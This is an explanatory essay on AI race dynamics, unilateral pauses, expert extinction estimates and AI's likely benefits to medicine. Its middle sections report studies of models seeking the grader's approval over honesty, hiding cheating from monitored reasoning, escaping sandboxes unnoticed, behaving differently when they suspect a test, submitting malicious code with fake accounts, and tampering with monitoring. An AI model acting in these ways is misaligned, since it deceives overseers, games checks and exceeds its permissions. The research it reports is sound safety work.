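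In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a leading company pushes its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He also points to Amodei's concession that the Race to the Top works to some extent for companies that are not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could stay out of the lead and keep part of the eight-point benefit while adding less than five points of harm.

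Nobody has measured either effect, but Musk's account of how OpenAI and then Anthropic sped up the race gives some reason to worry about the harm. Even if each new company was right that it was more careful than the others, it could still have increased the danger for everyone.

The example also assumes that the first launch determines the outcome. If a reckless rival could launch a year later and kill everyone anyway, launching first would achieve less. Amodei answers that well-built AI would be among the best defences against AI that others built carelessly.

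### Racing against other countries

People who say that others will build AGI often mean China. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the view that a country, usually the United States, should try to get AGI before its competitors in its own interest. They say this view assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who controls it, and that others are racing or likely to race.

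On this view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The first two rows of the table give the paper's illustrative scores for one side. The last row, which is not from the paper, assumes that a decision to race adds enough risk of catastrophe to lower the racer's score by 1.5 points.

| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
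|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Race, counting the extra risk | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Once the extra risk is included, racing is the best reply only to a rival that also races. Each side's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do, so a credible promise to hold back becomes valuable to both. If the extra risk subtracted more than two points, racing would be a mistake whatever the rival did.

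Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, and argue that a country can influence whether its opponent races through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. Announcing a race makes the opponent more likely to join it.

They also name dangers that remain even if the builder is careful. If governments believe that AGI will let its owner dominate the world, they have a reason to start a war before an enemy finishes building it. A well-aligned American AGI would alarm China as much as a badly aligned one, and possibly more. The launch risks in the earlier example don't include the risk of such a war, so the example makes joining look better than it is.

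The paper counts Altman and Amodei among the advocates of racing because both have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. Amodei now denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He still wants export controls to keep China behind, which fits half of the paper's definition of racing, but he also wants his own side to slow down. He welcomes the hotline that the United States and China have set up for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is much less than an agreement to slow down, but it is some evidence that the two governments can cooperate on AI.

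### Stopping alone

If a company believes its work might kill everyone, the obvious response is to stop and tell people why. In autumn 2026 this idea became known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone who rejects it needs an exceptionally good reason.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks three options in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). The best would be a pause by everyone, including governments, and the next best would be a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. The fallback, which Alexander calls Plan C, is for those companies to build the largest lead they can, use it to work on safety, and release their AI just before less careful rivals catch up. This plan resembles Bostrom's advice to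 hurry to AGI and then wait, and it has the same weakness, since Bostrom estimates that leading developers are only a few months ahead.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He compares it to the openly nationalist case for racing. The tone is different, but in both cases people who believe they are the good guys hurry to build something dangerous before the bad guys do. Anyone who is sure of their own virtue can follow such a plan, even if they are wrong about it. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause.

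In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a middle course in which a company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes the research if nobody else pauses. This answers much of the worry that a pause would hand the lead to somebody worse.

The earlier example shows roughly when such a pause would be worthwhile. Say the careful company has a launch risk of 15% and a 25% chance of launching first, while its rivals' risk is 45%. The total risk is then 37.5%. If the company pauses and nobody follows, suppose its chance of launching first drops to 20%, which raises the total to 39%. If the others do follow, and everyone gains a year in which all the risks fall by a tenth, the total drops to about 34%. Pausing therefore lowers the risk on average if the chance that others follow is above about 29%. A company can't show that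 pausing is a mistake just by asserting that others would never follow, since pausing may be the only way to find out.

Irving doubts that companies would find a conditional pause much easier to accept than an outright one. They would have to rely on ambiguous evidence of what their rivals were doing to decide whether to resume, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

Both leading companies have in fact slowed down on their own during 2026, though briefly.

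| Company | What it did | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning, as it announced on 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | Promised to wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

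Axios reported the August pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. In November, OpenAI gave the dates of the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*. That pause began after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet. Amodei said Anthropic's delay did not follow any incident.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic used the delay to move more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and other safeguards. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. In September, the company had committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whatever its rivals did, and in October it agreed terms with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. That commitment doesn't slow development by itself, but without something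 like it, rivals would have to take a company's word that it had paused.

A company that is a few months ahead can pause for a few weeks and still be ahead. The claim that others will build AGI anyway is therefore an objection only to pauses long enough to use up the lead.

The 14-day wait has drawn the most criticism, because Amodei himself recommends that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate self-improving AI from AI that nobody can stop, the 14-day waits would total 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85.

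On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. That is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the danger, while 84 days is much shorter. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment and a small first step, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, even if its competitors don't.

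### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He accused both companies on X of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

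*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure on it, not that it is fake. Researchers can see the hazards, but they carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

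Amodei says the right choices can make the risk very small, but the person leading Anthropic's alignment work admits to not yet knowing what all of those choices are. The two statements are compatible, but the admission makes it harder to argue that careful builders lower the risk. Together, the statements support building more powerful systems only if Anthropic can find a plan before it needs one, or if its rivals would do worse.

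Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger but disagree about what one person should do. A researcher who stays can tell themselves that the company would hire someone else if they left. Companies reason the same way about one another, and this reasoning may well be right about the research. But Coxon's departure also had a public effect that hiring a replacement won't undo. Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed the warning the next day and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

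### Whether money shapes the reasoning

Some cynics have a simpler explanation for the companies' warnings: talk of extinction sells the product, because people assume that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone is also capable enough to run a business. Others say the companies use the warnings to encourage regulations that only they can afford to meet.

Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. For example, Altman published a blog post about the threat from superhuman AI in 2015, months before OpenAI was founded. Coxon, who had just given up a job in the industry, also denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt.

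These replies show that the fear is probably sincere, but they don't rule out that money influences the decision to build. Someone can honestly believe that AI might kill everyone and still find the arguments for building it more convincing than they would if accepting them meant losing their job. All three arguments support what an ambitious company would want to do anyway.

Amodei nearly concedes this about the whole industry. In January he wrote that AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year, and that such a "glittering prize" makes it very hard for civilization to impose any restraint on the technology. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which makes personal greed a less likely motive. But the company still needs revenue to stay at the front of the field, where its strategy works best.

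The pressure grew when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Its offering on 19 November raised a record $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The shares fell below the $83 offer price within days, but were back at about $99 when Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait. He recommends 60 to 90 days, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the shorter wait partly to investors, who want new models quickly.

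Fear of falling behind a less careful rival would explain the gap equally well. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because a lead is worth money and Anthropic says it also needs one for safety. Amodei says the company has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Less than two weeks after going public, it delayed a model, which is at least some evidence for his claim. He has also promised a longer delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory in January. The company itself will judge whether that progress is satisfactory, while its shareholders wait for the model.

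## How likely catastrophe is: model tests and expert estimates

Hubinger, who studies misaligned models for a living, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so researchers can only test parts of the argument on the models they have.

If catastrophe is the default, today's models should already show some signs of it. Ordinary training would tend to give them goals their developers did not intend, fixing visible faults would sometimes leave hidden ones, and good behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. The case for catastrophe would be much weaker if today's models showed none of these signs. Even if they show all of them, pessimists still have to argue that the faults will persist in far more powerful systems and become fatal.

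### Pleasing the grader

In training, a model that acts to get its graders' approval can look just like one that tries to help. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell the two apart. They changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too.

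They made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader that scores the model's work rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The copy trained on the first set would keep the promise more often than the other copy if the model follows its developers' wishes, and less often if it pursues a higher score.

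The researchers used snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from early and late in a training run meant only to improve capabilities, with no safety training. Each figure in the table comes from about 300 trials.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
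| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second experiment counts against the explanation that later snapshots were simply more suggestible. The team ran 14 coding tests on harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. When the documents described a conflict between the grader's preferences and those of users or developers, later snapshots favored the grader more than earlier ones did. When the conflict was only between other parties, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

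Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted something like this, since they expect training on a score to produce a goal that is only correlated with the score. Amodei, who says that later training mostly selects among humanlike personas and does little to create new goals, would presumably have expected a smaller change. On this point the evidence favours the pessimists. It also suggests that more training of the same kind won't help, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full marks, which leaves training nothing to correct.

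But the snapshots had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly released models seek reward. An optimist could also point to the last column of percentages, where the late snapshot was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A model that does whatever its grader rewards is quite manageable as long as a competent grader is present. Højmark and colleagues worry that a flawed grader would get work that only looked right, and that without any grader, nothing would tie the model to its developers' intentions. Graders are most likely to misjudge work when it comes from a superintelligence.

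### A penalty that hid the fault

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. They could then penalise a model whenever it writes that it plans to cheat. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which this happened by accident, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

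It was a small run that fed into no production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating cases that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

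If the signs in the solutions track actual cheating, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell from 89 to 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement, even though cheating had increased.

A pessimist would have predicted that training would remove the evidence of the fault without fixing it. An optimist such as Barnett expects developers to see faults and patch them, and here the obvious patch failed. Yet the episode fits the optimist's broader view fairly well, because Google noticed the problem in a small run and now cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google was able to notice it because cheating left traces in the solutions, which researchers could compare with what the model had written.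 A fault that left no such traces would be much harder to discover this way.

### Better behaviour, harder to check

In tests in 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were turned off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

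In November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. The newer model behaves better in Anthropic's tests, but several other measurements have moved in a worrying direction. The table draws on *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), and *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's December tests. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach.

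| Measurement | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the model used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox | 39% (Mythos 5) | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) |
| Attempts to leave a weak simulated sandbox, on instruction, that succeeded without setting off an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Mythos 5.2) |
| Hardest maths problems solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
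| Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped what the model did | 32% (Opus 5) | 43% (Mythos 5.2) |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is what optimists predict. Anthropic greatly reduced a visible fault within a few model versions. Another of its models, Opus 5.5, had already reached 3.3%, so Mythos 5.2's result wasn't a fluke of one training run. A pessimist could accept all of this, because the treacherous turn also begins with good behaviour. But the prediction that visible misbehaviour would grow steadily with capability was wrong for these models.

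The 45% measures ability and the 3.1% measures inclination, so the two figures don't conflict. For the 45%, AISI told a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, to try to get out. The model refused in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes. Counting the refusals, it got out unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor could see the model's actions but not its reasoning, and it caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated steps.

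Written reasoning helps monitors only if models need to write to work through a problem. The maths test measures how much a model can work out without writing, and a model that can solve a 40-minute problem this way could presumably also settle on a short plan. AISI also asked models to leave particular topics out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The models were following instructions, so the test doesn't measure how often they conceal things unprompted.

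In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". This favours the pessimists, since someone who expects oversight to save humanity would have predicted that monitors would at least keep pace. It favours them more strongly than most evidence in this debate because the warning came before the measurements.

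AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. OpenAI's experience supports this. Its agents tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of OpenAI's internal work, but their written reasoning showed these attempts openly, and METR found no evidence that any of them had successfully tampered with that reasoning. However, AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

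### When a model suspects a test

In 96% of runs of one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This is compatible with the 43% in the table, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. For the 43%, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model looked for a link between awareness of the test and a particular choice. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

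Suspicion of being tested could greatly lower a model's measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3.1% of tests, and only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects 43% of the tests, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 57%, so its real rate, when it doesn't suspect a test, is 5.4%. The real rate is 31% if it suspects 90% of the tests, and 78% if it suspects 96%. The same score could therefore come from a model that rarely misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test or from one that usually does, and the score becomes less informative as suspicion approaches 100%.

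This is an extreme assumption, and a model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. In each, the model's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model that thinks nothing is real may act in ways it otherwise wouldn't, as people do in video games. Some test results could therefore exaggerate the danger rather than understate it.

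Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but one that depends on detecting an evaluation might disappear outside the laboratory.

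One way to find out is to adapt the o3 experiment. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through training because it might have seen a preference stated in its instructions as a trap. Researchers could use the same method to give two copies of a model different beliefs about whether they are being observed, then compare how the copies behave. The method isn't foolproof, since some of the models recognised even this set-up as a test, and one chose to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

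### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

A company that wants to call its model safe has to combine results like these into a judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, before Mythos 5.2 existed, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. The report gives four kinds of evidence for the last claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the details of how Anthropic trained these models, and direct tests of their alignment.

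Several independent checks can justify more confidence than any one of them. Suppose each of four checks has a 30% chance of missing a severely misaligned model. If they fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is less than 1%. But if they share a weakness that makes them all miss the same models, the chance stays at 30%. Experience with earlier models and direct tests could share such a weakness if the models recognise tests. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale".

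METR's reviewers worked only from the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight and disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed it, though the company redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. METR has since gained much better access, so later reviews should carry more weight. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that misalignment risk from the new model is low, but says that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes up its mind, so its risk ratings are "ultimately" a "function of vibes".

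After finding the four incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as bad. This is what an optimist would have predicted. But four incidents in 481 million transcripts don't imply that serious misbehaviour happens once in 120 million tries, because in most of those transcripts the model probably never had the opportunity. The scan also covered only one kind of misbehaviour, and an earlier, smaller scan had missed one of the four incidents.

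So "low" is a fair summary of the risk from a model that people can still switch off, provided that the model doesn't behave much better just because it recognizes it's being tested. The rating is little evidence about the risk from a model several generations later, so Hubinger can accept his employer's rating without changing his own estimate.

### Estimates that answer different questions

Researchers in other parts of the field also give sizeable probabilities. In a widely cited survey from late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. They asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using three versions of the question for different respondents. The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause this was 5%, with or without a 100-year limit. The median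 was 10% for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause it.

Those answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Mentioning a vivid cause seems to have doubled the estimate.

The survey also predates AI proving famous conjectures and attacking real computer systems, so respondents' answers might be higher or lower now. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists' median estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

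| Source | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit, or 100 years | None |
| Surveyed researchers, 2023 | 10% (median) | The same, through loss of control | No limit | None |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% (median) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% (median) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None |
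| Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | None stated |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None stated |
| MIRI | "The expected outcome" | Extinction | No limit | Someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's |

The second column alone can't rank these people from calm to frightened, because their estimates also differ in the other columns. Hubinger's figure, which Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported on 9 September, covers a single decade. A 10% risk in every decade would add up to 65% over a century, far above the surveyed researchers' 5%. But if nearly all the danger comes from one launch within the decade, the risk over the century is hardly more than 10%.

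The missing condition matters just as much. Suppose only superintelligence could kill everyone. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and is 90% sure that superintelligence will arrive by then, puts the risk of extinction if it arrives at about 11%. Someone who gives the same 10% but thinks superintelligence has only a 20% chance of arriving in that time puts that risk at 50%. Both would report 10%, but they would give very different answers to whether catastrophe is the default.

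The difference in outcomes can have the opposite effect on the estimates. The survey counts permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, whereas Hubinger counts only everyone dying. Someone who expected AI to take over but keep humans alive could answer 90% to the survey and close to zero to Hubinger's question.

### A mathematician starts reading

The mathematician Timothy Gowers won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 1998. He is neither an AI developer nor a safety researcher. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he describes how he came to take the question seriously. Jacob Tsimerman announced, just after receiving his own Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman then founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and invited Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers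 accepted because he didn't know how worried he should be.

He had avoided finding out. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without working hard to prevent it. He compares this avoidance to his refusal to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and stay a meat-eater. Some experts who sound relaxed may have avoided the subject for similar reasons. People who have given up careers over AI risk might find it equally uncomfortable to conclude that they were wrong.

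Gowers sorts the arguments into layers. The bottom layer contains whatever occurs to people when they first think about the subject, the next contains the standard replies, then come replies to those replies, and so on. In a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, he mainly argued that an AI would have to want things in order to want to kill people, and that it wasn't clear an AI would want anything. He now thinks he offered Yudkowsky little more than bottom-layer arguments. The standard reply to his main argument is that an AI can want something, in the relevant sense, without having feelings.

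Pessimists have an answer to the objection that people can't infer an AI's goals by counting possible goals, which is itself a reply to a reply. Having a further answer doesn't mean they win the argument. Gowers found Yudkowsky and Soares's book better than he had expected and finished it within 24 hours, but says he is "far too uncertain" to try to persuade anyone of a particular position.

Despite his uncertainty, he still cares about reducing the risk. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He can make that calculation without knowing whether the total risk is 2% or 40%, but he needs some reason to believe the work would achieve that reduction.

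### Why expert estimates are weak evidence

Nobody can build up a track record of predicting human extinction the way weather forecasters can with rain. Forecasters issue hundreds of forecasts a year, soon discover whether it rains on 30% of the days when they gave a 30% chance, and learn from their errors. An expert on training models may know a great deal about what current ones do, but the likelihood of catastrophe also depends on politics, how competing companies behave, and how far today's results apply to systems that haven't been built.

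A good record on easier questions may not carry over either. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did so by more, which is a reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate less. It doesn't show that the true figure is high, because fast progress could make AI more useful for safety research as well as more dangerous.

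Survey results also depend on who is asked and who replies. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. The low response rate would not bias the result if worried and unworried researchers were equally likely to reply, but if worried researchers were twice as likely, a field in which only a third were worried would look evenly split. Selection is stronger among people who work on AI safety, because many chose the job out of fear, while AI companies tend to attract people who think the technology is worth building.

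Expert opinion is still some evidence. Thousands of people who understand the technology would be unlikely to give a median estimate of 5% to something with no real chance of happening, and many of the people who are concerned don't profit from sounding alarmed. The estimates make the danger hard to dismiss, but they are far too imprecise to show whether the launch risk is 5% or 50%.

Predictions about the near future are better because they can be checked. AISI's warning about oversight is one example. Pessimists and optimists could commit to similar predictions before each new generation of models, such as whether the late snapshots of the next training run will favour the grader even more, or whether safety training will remove the effect.

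Researchers can also measure how good their tests are by planting the fault they are looking for. Højmark and colleagues tried their method on a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that others had trained to cheat for reward. They measured an average shift towards the grader's preferences of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A developer could plant hidden goals in many models and count how many its safety tests catch.

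Knowing what share of planted goals the tests catch would help developers judge how much a passing result should reassure them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden goal, and the model passes every test. If the tests catch 90% of planted goals and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to 2.4%. If they catch half, it falls only to 11%. Goals that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones, so the real chances could be higher. If the tests caught fewer planted goals with each new generation, developers would have reason to worry more even while their models' scores improved.

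## How large the benefits would be and what risk they justify

A 5% risk of killing everyone would be outrageous for a better search engine, but many people might accept it for an end to ageing. To judge whether superintelligence is worth a given risk, we need a forecast of what an aligned one would deliver and a way to weigh those benefits against the risk.

### A century of biology in a decade

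The most detailed optimistic forecast is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. It describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies. Amodei guessed that, if everything went right, such AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of being built. He thought people could then prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and live to about 150.

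Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei infers that enough talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries ten times as fast. He doubts that they could make them 100 times as fast, because experiments take time and some depend on earlier results.

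CRISPR shows that biologists can overlook a great discovery for decades, but we can't infer from it how many others they are overlooking now. The forecast for cancer is also bolder than it sounds. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would be 87% lower after a century, and a 95% fall would take almost 150 years.

### More ideas than anyone can test

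AI is already speeding up the early stages of research. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes two systems featured in *Nature* in 2026, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. Both did in hours the reading and analysis that would take a research team weeks or months, and Robin identified a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. However, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* notes that the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries "remains short", and that the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields that already had good data, such as structural biology.

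A few drugs that AI helped to design have reached patients. In 2025, Insilico Medicine reported in *Nature Medicine* on rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, far too few to show that the drug saves lives.

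The bottleneck seems to be moving from having ideas to testing them. Experiments remain slow and expensive, as Stanford HAI points out, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. A surplus of ideas can still help scientists choose better ones to test, provided they can tell which ones are better.

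AI's progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how fast it will advance medicine. AI has proved famous conjectures in the past year, but a computer can check a proof, while testing a treatment requires waiting to see whether people get ill or recover.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that faster thinking doesn't speed up everything equally. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the whole trip to 1.2 hours, which is only 2.5 times as fast. Medicine might gain even less. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, discovering it ten times as fast shortens the total from 12 years to 8.4.

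### Whether trials can take a year

Amodei replies that trials will get shorter too. Many are slow because they test drugs that barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. In an interview in early 2026, he speculated that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year.

The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo thinks he is confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* uses osteoporosis as a test case because rat experiments already predict unusually well which drugs will work. About 84% of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. But they still take three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough participants to break bones. The trials involve 10,000 to 16,000 people and cost $500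 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

Both are right about some drugs. Suppose 10,000 people aged 70 join a trial and half of them take a drug. About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, so we would expect 100 deaths in the untreated half. If the drug halves the death rate at once, only 50 people in the treated half die, and a year is long enough to show that it works. If it cuts deaths by a tenth, the result is 100 deaths against 90, a gap that chance could easily produce. A drug that people must start taking at 40 is even harder to test. Even if it halved their death rate, we would expect about 10 deaths against 5 in the first year, and a drug that slowed ageing might have no visible effect for decades.

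Long trials also don't rule out a tenfold increase in the rate of progress. If researchers tested ten times as many drugs at once, ten times as many would come out, though the first wouldn't arrive any sooner. That would require far more patients and money. It also works less well when each trial has to build on the last, and Teslo argues that AI needs data from early human trials to design better drugs.

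Some of the delay has little to do with intelligence. Trials can finish sooner if regulators accept an early sign of benefit, such as denser bones, instead of waiting for evidence of fewer fractures. Teslo reports that getting bone density accepted as such a sign in trials of osteoporosis drugs took 12 years, mainly because companies held the data separately, few people had a reason to pay for the work, and the regulatory process was slow.

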